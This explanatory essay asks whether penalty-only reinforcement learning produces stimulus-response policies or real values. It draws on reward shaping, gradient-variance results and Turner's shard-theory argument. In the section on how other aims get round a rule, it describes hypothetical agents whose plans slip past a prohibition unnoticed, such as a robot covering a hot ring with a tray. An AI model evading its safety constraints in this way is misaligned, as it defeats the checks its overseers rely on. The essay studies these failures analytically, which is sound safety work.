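# Does Penalty-Only Feedback Produce Stimulus-Response Policies in Reinforcement Learning?

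## Penalties, policies and values: what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward can be negative, so a designer can teach an agent entirely with penalties.

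Researchers disagree about what an agent learns from penalty-only feedback, which is never positive. The agent may learn only rules of the form "in this situation, do not do that", or it may also learn which outcomes are bad and which are better, and use that knowledge to guide its actions in new situations. Psychologists face much the same question about a rat that stops pressing a lever after a shock.

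### A robot, a sink and a hot stove

A kitchen robot, for example, carries cups from a table to a sink, with a hot stove in between. No trip has a total reward above zero. The straight route takes the robot's arm across the burner, and the resulting damage gives a reward of −10. The detour along the wall takes two extra steps, and the designer set a reward of −1 for each, so the total is −2.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. Suppose the robot starts out picking each route half the time. The value of standing at the table is then −6, halfway between −10 and −2. Reward and value can differ a lot. Standing beside the burner brings no penalty, but that spot has a low value if the robot usually reaches out from there.

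The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average in that situation. It is written A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and V(s) is the value of the situation. The detour's advantage is −2 − (−6) = +4, and the straight route's is −4. So an action that brings only penalties can still have a positive advantage.

Many learning algorithms exploit this by subtracting a number called the baseline, usually the expected reward, from the reward before they update the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) warns students against reading the baseline as a penalty or an extra reward.

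Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from stored values. With two equally likely routes and a step size of one, such an algorithm changes the robot's preference for the route it took by half the score, and changes its preference for the other route by the same amount in the opposite direction. Without a baseline, a detour trip lowers the preference for the detour by 1 and a burn raises it by 5, an average gain of 2 per trip. Subtracting a baseline of −6 changes the scores from −2 and −10 to +4 and −4, so either kind of trip raises the preference for the detour by 2. The baseline removes noise without changing the average gain, but the detour's penalty of −2 now raises the preference for the detour instead of lowering it.

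### Three forms of penalty-only feedback

People use "penalty-only" for at least three different arrangements. In one, used in the kitchen example, every reward is zero or negative, and the algorithm learns from every trip, good or bad. Researchers routinely use such rewards for tasks with an ordinary goal. In mountain car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out of a valley, and every time step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches the top. The value of any position is then minus the expected number of steps remaining. The car learns to reach the top although it gets no reward for arriving. But the best policy depends on what is penalized. If the kitchen robot could stay at the table without penalty, its best policy would be never to carry a cup, because zero is the highest possible score.

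A trainer can also discard the successful episodes and update the policy only on the failed ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, did this with language models that solve mathematics problems. An automatic checker scored each answer +1 or −1. In one set of runs, the researchers used only the −1 answers, and each update made those answers less likely. Correct answers could gain probability only indirectly, from what the wrong answers lost.

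The difference between these two arrangements depends more on the algorithm than on the scores. If every good trip scores 0 and every bad trip scores −1, an algorithm with no baseline multiplies the good trips' updates by zero and learns only from the bad ones. If the algorithm first subtracts the average score, the same scores push the policy toward good trips as well as away from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that the common algorithms for this kind of training rescale rewards so that each batch averages zero. A designer who gives only penalties may therefore be unknowingly training on something like praise.

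In the remaining arrangement, a human teacher says "no" when the robot's arm drifts towards the burner and is otherwise silent. What the robot should learn depends on what the teacher means. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two accounts of how people expect a learner to treat their rewards and punishments, either as quantities to maximise or as comments on the action. The comment account fitted people's behaviour better in two experiments with a virtual animal-training task. A robot that counts each "no" as −1 will accept one to save two steps, whereas a robot that treats "no" as a comment on the action will take the extra steps to avoid it.

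A trainer's silence is also ambiguous. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) showed in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that people give feedback in many different ways. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that some trainers use a lack of feedback to signal whether an action was correct or incorrect, and that an algorithm can learn significantly faster if it interprets this silence accurately. If silence means "correct", a trainer who gives only explicit penalties is still giving positive feedback whenever they stay silent.

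None of this determines how many different situations the teacher gives penalties in. A robot penalized at only one stove in one kitchen has had little chance to learn anything general about heat, and a robot praised at only one sink is limited in the same way. An experiment that compares penalties in one room with rewards in fifty mostly measures the effect of the number of rooms.

### Punishment, avoidance and "negative reinforcement"

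Psychologists' terms for these ideas conflict with those of machine learning researchers. In psychology, "reinforcement" normally makes a behaviour more frequent and "punishment" makes it less frequent. "Positive" and "negative" mean only that something is added or taken away. The table uses kitchen examples to illustrate the distinctions drawn in the review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018).

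| What happens | Psychologists' term | Effect on behaviour | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action brings something unpleasant | Positive punishment | The action becomes rarer | Touching the burner damages the arm |
| An action takes away something pleasant | Negative punishment | The action becomes rarer | Touching the burner cuts the robot's charging time |
| An action prevents or ends something unpleasant | Negative reinforcement (avoidance or escape) | The action becomes more frequent | Pressing a switch stops an alarm |
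| A cue comes before something unpleasant, whatever the agent does | Pavlovian fear conditioning | Defensive reactions, and a general drop in other activity | A buzzer sounds before every power surge |

Language-model researchers use "negative reinforcement" for what psychologists call punishment. In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, it means making wrong answers less likely. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, had already applied "negatively-reinforced" to text that appears only in training examples with the lowest possible reward. The word "penalty" avoids the conflict between the two usages.

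The psychologists' distinction between avoidance and punishment also matters because the two differ in which behaviour they specify. In avoidance, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues explain, a specific behaviour, such as pressing a lever, prevents the unpleasant event, while many others let it happen. In punishment, a specific behaviour causes the event, so the animal learns exactly what not to do but not which of the many safe alternatives to choose. This hardly matters when the kitchen has only two routes, since avoiding the straight one means taking the detour. In a kitchen with a thousand possible movements, a penalty on one gives very little information about which of the other 999 to choose.

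A laboratory animal can learn several things at once from one shock. A rat that stops pressing a lever may have learned that pressing brings the shock, or it may fear the place where the lever is. The drop in pressing looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter needs further measurements to tell them apart.

### Stimulus-response policies and two senses of "value"

In psychology, a stimulus-response policy is one in which a cue triggers an action directly, without any estimate of the outcome. *Motivational control of habits*, a brain-imaging study, repeats a classic definition of habits as behaviours "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus". Goal-directed actions depend instead on how much the agent currently values the goal and on what it knows about the consequences of acting. Whether penalties produce stimulus-response policies is an interesting question only in this narrow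 sense. In a looser sense, every policy is a set of stimulus-response rules because it maps situations to actions, so penalties and rewards both produce such policies trivially.

It is tempting to sort agents by algorithm at this point and call every policy-gradient agent a stimulus-response machine. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, explain why this is too quick. They grant that a basic policy-gradient agent acts by a direct mapping from situations to actions, with no stored values to consult. But it cannot learn without values. The rule for improving the policy is

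∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where J is the total reward the policy can expect, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and E is an average over the situations and actions the agent meets. In words: make an action more likely in proportion to its value, Q. The simplest algorithms estimate Q from the rewards that actually followed the action, use the estimate for one update and then discard it. Fox and Loewenstein call such values "volatile".

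The policy-gradient formula has the same form whether Q is positive or negative, so a robot that learned from rewards maps cues to actions just as directly as one that learned from penalties. The mapping may be a large neural network, which could compute something that works like a prediction of the outcome before it selects an action. We can't tell whether it does so just from knowing which algorithm trained it.

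The word "value" also has two meanings. So far it has meant a prediction of future reward. In everyday speech, and in much writing on AI alignment, a value is something an agent pursues across situations, the way a person values friendship. Alignment researcher Alex Turner describes how such a value might grow in the essay *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*. A baby first learns to drink juice that is right in front of her. Later she learns to turn towards nearby juice, because turning leads to drinking. Then she learns to cross the room for it, and eventually she can make plans in which juice is one aim among several. Each new step leads to a situation where her older habits take over and earn the reward.

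An agent can have values in either sense without having them in the other. A robot can store an accurate estimate of −10 for touching the burner and do nothing about stoves except step round them. Another robot may store no estimates once its training ends, yet still go out of its way in one kitchen after another to keep its arm cool. Whether penalties fail to instil values therefore depends on which sense is meant. The claim is plainly false if values are predictions, as the −6 at the kitchen table shows, but it is an open question if values are what the agent pursues.

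### Three tests

Neither the algorithm nor the sign of the reward determines whether a policy is stimulus-response, so the evidence has to come largely from behaviour. Three tests are useful.

The best-known test is outcome devaluation, in which researchers change the value of an outcome after training and check whether behaviour changes before any retraining. Adams and Dickinson ran an early and influential version in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and made some of them ill afterwards. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets, and the rats that had become ill pressed it less than the others from the start. Those rats had never experienced pressing followed by sickness, so most researchers conclude that they combined two pieces of knowledge: that pressing produced pellets, and that the pellets were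 now unappealing.

The test works with penalties too. In the avoidance tasks described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, people first learn responses that prevent a punishment. The experimenters then weaken the punishment and check whether people keep responding when no feedback follows. To test the robot, the experimenter would let it touch the burner while the stove is off, separately from its usual trips, and then put it back at the table. A robot that predicts the outcome should now take the straight route, while a stimulus-response robot will keep making the detour.

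Passing this test is more informative than failing it. An agent with stored action values also fails, because its value for the straight route stays at −10 until it takes that route again and finds the burner cold. A failure therefore shows that the agent does not work out what its action will lead to now, but the agent may still have values in the sense of predictions.

A failure can also result from incomplete devaluation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that this leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, a robot that still partly expects a burn may keep away even if its behavior is goal-directed. Similarly, in experiments reviewed by Eder and Dignath (2019) in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill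 of a food, left cue-driven action tendencies unchanged, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them.

Those experiments used Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, the basis for the new-cue test, which checks whether behaviour carries over to new cues for the same outcome. In this procedure, a person or animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, and separately learns that an action produces the same outcome. The experimenter then presents the cue to see whether it prompts the action. The cue and the action have never occurred together, so any link between them must depend on the outcome they share.

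Suppose all the robot's burns came from a glowing red ring. An experimenter then teaches it, well away from any route, that a certain beep means a hot surface, and plays the beep beside a dark glass hob. A rule of the form "red ring, pull back" does not cover this case. The new cue must not resemble the old one, because a robot that avoids an orange ring may only be treating orange as nearly red.

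The advance-action test checks whether the agent acts beforehand to bring about or avoid the outcome. For example, a robot might switch the stove off before it picks up the first cup. This test comes closest to value as pursuit, but its results are easy to misread because learning algorithms routinely pass a penalty back to the steps that led up to it. A robot that bears left at the doorway may therefore have learned to do so as a reflex. The test is most informative when training never penalised or rewarded the early action, such as using a switch that the robot has only seen someone else press.

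*Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, a study of avoidance learning in the human brain, starts from the observation that successful avoidance leaves nothing to reinforce it, because the unpleasant event does not occur. On standard theory the behaviour should soon die out, yet it appears to persist. The kitchen example suggests part of an answer. While the robot's estimate is still −6, a trip that scores −2 is better than expected, and a learner can use that difference much as it would use a reward. Once the estimate reaches −2, the difference is gone, and something else has to keep the avoidance going.

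### Four views

Turner's essay represents the view that penalties leave only local prohibitions, which block particular acts and do not develop into anything the agent pursues. A commenter on the essay informally argued the rival view that only the differences between rewards matter, so moving the zero point should not change how an agent trades one action off against another. A third view, which Zhu and colleagues support, is that penalties remove errors from what a model already knows, and good behaviour in new situations comes from its prior, the probabilities it gave to its possible outputs beforehand. The main evidence for this view is failure-only training, in which a language model learns only from its wrong answers. The fourth view is that the learning system determines whether a policy is stimulus-response, whatever the sign of the feedback. For example, *Habits without values*,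 by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, presents a model in which an action becomes a habit simply because the agent keeps repeating it.

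## The view that penalties leave only local prohibitions

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Alex Turner imagines developers who put an AI in realistic situations where it can kill people and penalise it whenever it does. He grants that the AI learns a strong rule, "If going to kill people, then don't", which is active in many situations. But he expects the rule to stay the same while the rest of the agent grows more capable, until the agent finds a way around it to pursue its other aims.

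The argument uses the vocabulary of shard theory, an account by Quintin Pope and Turner of how reinforcement shapes what people and AI systems care about. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. In an example from *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a person's reward system responds when a friend smiles. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. The simplest shards are close to stimulus-response rules. The overview *Shard Theory* describes them as circuits that produce a rote sequence of behaviour when a particular input appears. Turner claims that rewards can develop a shard beyond this stage but that penalties on an act usually can't.

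### How the juice reflex grows

In Turner's juice example, each new habit leads the baby to a situation where an older one takes over. She first turns towards the juice by chance. The drink that follows strengthens the drinking reflex again, along with the turning that came just before.

In a discussion that ricraz started in *ricraz's shortform*, a participant quoted the original shard theory essay on how a baby gets from this behavior to planning. Independently of any reward, the baby learns to predict what she will see, so she can know that the juice is behind her without looking. Rewards can then reinforce turning around when she knows the juice is there. They can also strengthen small rules such as "if this movement should bring a juice pouch into view, make it". Such a rule uses a prediction of the movement's result, so it is no longer stimulus-response in the narrow sense. Eventually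 the baby needs a planner that combines several aims, because if she keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult, she reaches neither.

The process reinforces itself because the more reliably the baby's old reflex makes her drink juice in front of her, the more she gains from the step before it, turning round. Turner gives no numbers, but suppose a drink is worth 1 and she gets nothing if she doesn't turn round. If she drinks one time in ten when juice is in front of her, turning is worth 0.1. If she drinks nine times in ten, turning is worth 0.9.

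### Why a prohibition stays local

For the kitchen robot, the calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose a burn carries a penalty of 10, and the robot reaches across the burner half the time when it stands beside it. The average penalty for standing there is 5, and an algorithm that passes penalties back to earlier steps will teach the robot to avoid the spot. Now suppose the robot has already learned to pull its arm back and burns itself only one time in a hundred. The average penalty falls to 0.1. If walking past the burner saves a single step, worth 1, the robot should walk past it. Learning the local prohibition has therefore removed most of the reason to learn anything more from the penalty.

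Turner thinks a rule against killing may strengthen somewhat when an agent that was about to kill someone stops, because the agent has avoided a penalty it predicted and the outcome is better than it expected. But he calls the rule "stubby" and doubts that it becomes more sophisticated or comes to influence the agent's decisions about what kind of agent to become.

The order of learning matters more than Turner's essay suggests. If the robot learns to keep away from the burner before its pull-back reflex is reliable, the penalty has already shaped behaviour one step earlier. The robot may then never learn that the reflex would have kept it safe. So early in training, a prohibition can spread to earlier steps, but it stops spreading once it works, unlike the juice reflex, which spreads best at that point.

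The argument also doesn't cover every use of negative rewards, because Turner has in mind a penalty on an event that the agent can avoid by doing almost anything else. In the mountain-car problem, the car receives only penalties, yet as it gets better at the last slope, the positions that lead there become more valuable, as in the juice example.

### How other aims get round the rule

Turner's agent also has other goals, such as getting paperclips, and a rule against killing makes some of them harder to achieve. If the agent considered removing the rule from its own mind, it would predict that this leads to killing, and the prediction would activate the rule and count against the plan. Turner instead expects the agent's other goals to favour plans in which killing is not a conspicuous part of the forecast, so the rule is never activated.

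The kitchen robot could do something similar without anything like an intention to cheat. Suppose it searches for short routes, and its rule rejects any plan that crosses a visible glowing red ring. A plan that first covers the ring with a metal tray passes, because the ring is no longer visible in the predicted scene, and the robot then drags its arm across the hot tray.

A person with richer aims can look further ahead. In *Shard Theory*, most people refuse heroin because they foresee it crowding out everything else they care about, and a student turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical. Both kinds of avoidance draw on positive aims. This fits Turner's remark that moral rules seem most durable when their consequences justify them. One commenter on Turner's essay recalled learning as a child not to lie because lying lost people's trust. The rule later became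 something like a holy commandment, but by then the commenter had also adopted ideals of scientific honesty and come to think that lies do serious damage. Turner accordingly advises training an AI to protect, save and help people, rather than only not to kill them.

A positive aim might not last either. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critic objected that an AI trained to value diamonds would also have many other shards, and saw no argument that reflection would leave it maximising diamonds in particular. Turner replied that an agent still motivated mainly by diamonds would reject plans that it knew would change its values. That is a reasonable answer for an agent that can already foresee such changes, but a prohibition has some of the same protection. In Turner's example, the prohibition counts against the obvious plan to remove it. A protective aim has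 the advantage of giving the agent a reason to search for threats, whereas a prohibition only applies to threats that the agent's forecast happens to reveal.

A more basic problem is that shard theory barely explains how reflexes turn into a planner. In the 2024 exchange, ricraz complained that it is not a theory or even a hypothesis, and mostly restates the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Another participant observed that the account starts with simple if-then rules and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining how one becomes the other. One of the theory's developers agreed that the gap is substantial. Turner's contrast depends on the missing explanation, because it requires the juice reflex to develop into planning and the prohibition not to.

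### Does the outcome depend on what the agent does?

Probably the best restatement of Turner's argument comes from a commenter called tailcalled, and it does not depend on whether the feedback is positive or negative. In this version, learning depends on policy-caused variance, which is how much the outcome varies with the agent's choices. A baby near some juice gets a drink only if it walks up to the juice. An agent with a rule against killing can usually stay so far from killing anyone that its choices make no difference to the outcome, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

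Positive aims can fail for the same reason. A person who always carries a juice dispenser doesn't need to learn to seek juice, and a person in a desert without juice has no chance to learn. Prohibitions are more prone to this problem because most of them are easy to satisfy.

The kitchen example shows how the learning signal disappears. The penalties for the two routes differ by 8. If the robot takes the detour with probability p, the policy-gradient algorithm from the previous section raises the robot's preference for the detour by 8 × p × (1 − p) on average. That is 2 when the robot chooses each route half the time, and about 0.08 when it takes the detour 99 times in 100. Two rewards that differ by 8 would give the same figures.

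Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. For a prompt x and a model with parameters θ, they showed that

‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD(r)^(2/3).

The left side is the size of the average push the prompt gives the model's parameters. V is the expected reward, L is the length of the output, and γ measures how strongly the model's output scores react to changes in its parameters. STD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible answers. When nearly all the likely answers get the same reward, the push is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

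A trainer who penalises everything a model does teaches it almost nothing. Razin and colleagues point out that this can happen when developers try to reverse an existing behaviour, because almost every answer the model is likely to give may be about equally bad. They found many prompts of this kind in three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the model's scores on them. It helped to train the model briefly on examples of good answers first. On some datasets, reinforcement learning with examples for only 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

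A later paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), extends the point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements, scores the outputs. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. Training can therefore be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if it gives similar scores to all the likely answers. The variance also depends on the language model being trained, because the same reward model may separate one language model's answers well and another's hardly at all. Similarly, a clumsy robot can learn more from a penalty for burns than a careful one can.

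Both results support tailcalled's emphasis on variance. But both papers treat a complete answer as a single choice, so they don't test whether one learned behaviour builds on another across many situations. Tailcalled also expects future algorithms to need less variance, because they will use models to follow outcomes through many layers of interaction. If that is right, prohibitions may be weak partly because of current methods.

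### Large regions and small targets

Another commenter compared seeking juice with avoiding mouldy food. Only a few of the situations a person could be in involve drinking juice, so reaching one takes some steering. There are many ways to eat mouldy food but far more ways not to, so a person can avoid it without steering toward any particular situation. On this view, positive aims lead to planning because few situations satisfy them.

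The commenter pointed out that this explanation creates a difficulty for Turner. In a world where people die at the slightest carelessness, the situations in which nobody dies would be the small target, so "don't kill" should grow into planning as well. Another participant agreed that the rule would become more sophisticated in such a world, but still saw a difference. The participant argued that the juice shard leads the agent to places where the shard acts again and is rewarded again, whereas a "don't kill" rule would keep applying in new situations because killing is easy in that world, not because the rule led the agent to them. The participant admitted they could not say exactly what the important difference was.

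The first commenter wasn't fully convinced, because avoiding mouldy food can take several steps, such as throwing out old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them. Juice may differ because people can keep getting better at finding it, whereas they soon learn to avoid mould and then have little left to learn. The commenter came to think that tailcalled's variance was probably the more fundamental explanation, and that small targets are one common source of it. This seems right, but it weakens the claim about penalties in general, because a designer can make a bad outcome hard to avoid, so that an agent has plenty to learn from being penalised for it.

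### Does the zero point matter?

The commenter who raised the earlier objection that only differences between rewards matter also suggested that zero affects whether an agent wants to face a choice at all. The agent has a reason to bring the choice about if at least one option is positive, and to avoid it if both are negative. The commenter conceded that this ignores opportunity cost. A robot that faces −2 or −10 at the kitchen table will still go there if every other place gives a reward of −20.

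Turner answered that the argument about differences holds only for optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible, and that real training stops short of them. A positive reward strengthens circuits such as "approach juice" and makes them more general, while a negative reward weakens them. Two learners with identical differences between rewards could therefore develop different circuits and behave differently in new situations. The commenter accepted this but still thought it useful to check what the optimal policy would do.

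Turner's answer holds when a negative reward produces a weakening update, but a baseline can reverse the update, as it did in the kitchen robot's detour. In some settings, adding a constant to every reward also provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The effect Turner describes requires the penalised act to do worse than the agent's average, and a rewarded act could do that too.

### Run and tumble

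A comparison from biology suggests a deeper asymmetry between reward and penalty. Some bacteria swim straight while things are going well and turn in a random new direction when they are not, a pattern biologists call run and tumble. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, proposes that a signal in the human brain, which he calls valence, controls thoughts in much the same way. The brain keeps the current thought or plan active when valence is positive, but discards it and picks another, partly at random, when valence is negative. Byrnes guesses that the signal descends from a similar mechanism in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

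If the comparison holds, a good signal carries much more information than a bad one. It singles out the current plan, while a bad signal leaves all the others open, as in the kitchen with a thousand possible movements. The blog post *18. Positive Feedback is More Efficient Than Negative Feedback* (2025) recommends that people work out what they want and reward it, instead of punishing what they don't want. But this concerns how quickly someone learns, and a slow learner may still arrive at the same policy.

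Byrnes also says he is mainly interested in what the brain does now, not in how it learns, so the comparison supports Turner only indirectly. One of his examples counts against a strict version of the view. A person who feels cold thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. The walk is unpleasant and its purpose is to escape something worse, but the thought is appealing because it includes the expected result. So people can make plans solely to escape something bad. In a later post in the series, *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes does hold that people generally find it easier to work out how something might happen when they want it to happen.

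A commenter on Turner's essay drew a related distinction between not wanting to kill and wanting not to kill. Someone who merely doesn't want to kill rejects plans that involve killing when they come up for other reasons, but wanting not to kill can itself lead to new plans, as the cold person's wish to be warmer does. Turner in effect predicts that penalizing an act only teaches an agent to reject plans that include it.

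### What the view predicts

Turner attributes all this to his "current guesses and intuitions", which he doesn't explain, and his essay contains no experiments. *Shard Theory* says the wider programme probably won't succeed. In the exchange that ricraz started, the developer who conceded the gap had since turned to experiments, and cited a study of a maze-solving network as evidence that real systems develop several situational shards. The study supports the general picture, but it doesn't show that penalties and rewards build different kinds of shard.

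Turner doesn't discuss the three tests from the previous section, but his view implies a prediction for each. In outcome devaluation, a robot with a bare prohibition should keep detouring after touching the cold burner, because the burner itself triggers the rule, whatever damage the robot expects. This result would only weakly support Turner, since a robot with stored action values would do the same.

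The new-cue test is less clear. A beep that means heat shouldn't activate a rule tied to a red ring, but Turner assumes a rule that many situations activate, and *Shard Theory* allows different shards to share one model of the world. If the robot's rule draws on a general concept of hot surfaces, the beep could activate it. A successful transfer would therefore not refute Turner, although it would show that a prohibition doesn't have to be narrow.

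His view makes its clearest prediction about whether a robot will act before it meets any heat. A robot that has learned to protect its arm should switch the stove off before it starts work, but one that has learned only to pull back from heat should not, even if it has seen someone else use the switch. On Tailcalled's account, penalties alone should teach a robot to use the switch if the kitchen is so cramped that even a careful robot often gets burned, because it would then have enough penalties to learn from.

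## The view that only differences in reward matter, and where it fails

The commenter who told Turner that only differences between rewards matter was drawing on a standard result in reinforcement learning theory. The result goes further than the comment, because it shows that any task that rewards success has a penalty-only equivalent with the same best policy. Penalties by themselves therefore can't stop an agent from learning what to do. But the proofs assume conditions that real training often doesn't meet.

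### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, designers usually make later rewards count for less. A number γ between 0 and 1, the discount, sets how much less. A reward one step away counts γ times its size, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, the agent collects an extra

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 10 from every reward lowers the value of every situation and every action by exactly 100. An action that was better than another by 3 is still better by 3, so the advantages and the best policy stay the same. If no reward was above 10 to begin with, the feedback is now penalty-only.

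*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) states this result for any constant and adds that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

### From a constant to a potential

Designers often want to change rewards less uniformly. An agent rewarded only at the goal may wander for a long time before it finds anything to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can easily lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that received a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

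In Klassen's simplified version, a bicycle gets −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back therefore give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without a discount, a bicycle that goes back and forth forever collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

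F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. For the bicycle, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. Moving back then costs the 3 that moving forward earned, and circling no longer pays.

Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. The agent can't influence the remaining −Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the run began. Let Q*(s, a) be the value, in the original task, of taking action a in situation s and behaving perfectly afterwards. In the shaped task, that value becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a situation loses the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The same subtraction applies to any policy's values, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

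A constant c is the special case in which every situation has the potential −c/(1 − γ). Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least some tasks. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

### A penalty equal to the regret

One choice of potential turns any task into a penalty-only one. Let V*(s) be the value of a situation under the best policy, and use it as the potential. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, showed that the expected reward for an action then becomes

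Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a),

the action's advantage under the best policy. No action can be better than the best one, so this number is never positive. It is zero for the best action, and for every other action it equals the regret, meaning what the agent loses by taking that action even if it acts perfectly from then on.

A robot moves along a corridor of three cells that leads to a goal. It gets 10 for entering the goal and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The cell next to the goal is worth 10, the middle cell 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the far cell 8.1. From the middle cell, a step forward now scores 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, staying put scores 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and going back scores 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

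| Robot's position | Forward | Stay | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the goal (worth 10) | 0 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Middle cell (worth 9) | 0 | −0.9 | −1.71 |
| Far cell (worth 8.1) | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 (hits the wall) |

Entering the goal now scores 10 − 10 = 0, the same as any other correct step, but a robot that minimises its penalties will still walk straight to the goal.

The robot can behave perfectly without looking ahead, by picking the action with the smallest immediate penalty in each cell. As Zou and colleagues point out, an agent can tell from the immediate score whether an action was a mistake, and never has to consider whether a penalised action might lead to more reward later. The robot only has to learn three rules of the form "in this cell, go forward", so penalty-only feedback can produce a stimulus-response policy that is also the best possible policy.

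The sign of the rewards doesn't affect whether the robot can ignore the future. If the designer adds 2 to every number in the table and keeps giving 2 per step after the robot arrives, every score is positive and the robot can still ignore the future. If the designer instead subtracts 10 from each of the original rewards, the robot has to look ahead, because all three actions from the middle cell now give −10 and only an estimate of what comes later can separate them.

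An agent has less reason to learn about consequences when the feedback already takes them into account. A teacher who says "no" at the moment the robot turns the wrong way gives something close to a regret penalty, while a damage sensor doesn't, because the damage comes after the mistake. A robot that learned only from the teacher may have learned nothing about the goal, and if someone moves the goal to the other end of the corridor, the robot will keep going the old way until the teacher's objections change.

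Penalizing an agent by its regret requires knowing V*, and anyone who knows V* has already solved the task, but designers can use an estimate instead. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen describes, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, so a reasonable guess at a square's value is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. Zou and colleagues trained a network to estimate values across many similar tasks and used its estimates to shape rewards in new tasks, where agents then learned faster. A reward model that has learned an advantage instead of an ordinary reward gives much the same kind of score.

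The regret version also avoids positive scores only on average. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery and a forward step fails one time in five, leaving the robot where it was. The middle cell is then worth about 8.57 and the next one about 9.76. A successful step from the middle scores about +0.21 and a slip about −0.86, which average out to zero given how often each happens. A designer who wants strictly penalty-only feedback would have to give each action its average score, regardless of how the particular step turned out.

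### When the agent can end the episode

The sum c/(1 − γ) applies only if the rewards never stop. Suppose the far cell of the original corridor has an exit that ends the episode and gives no reward. The robot gets 0 if it leaves and 8.1 if it walks to the goal, so it should walk. Now the designer subtracts 5 from the reward for every step, including the step through the exit. Leaving gives −5. Walking to the goal gives −5 for the first step, −4.5 for the second after discounting, and 0.81 × (10 − 5) = 4.05 for the third, a total of −5.45. The best policy is now to leave, as it is for any per-step penalty above about 4.74.

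A bonus causes the opposite problem. If the designer gives the robot a bonus of more than about 1.11 for every step, the robot does best by never entering the goal, because entering it would end the bonuses.

In both cases the designer has changed the rewards during the episode but not after it. Mathematically, an agent whose episode has ended stays in a final state forever and receives zero reward. If the penalty of 5 continued there, the total penalty would be 50 for leaving and 41.9 for reaching the goal, and the difference would again be 8.1. The regret version of the corridor avoids the problem in another way, because leaving through the exit forfeits 8.1 and the robot would therefore receive a penalty of 8.1.

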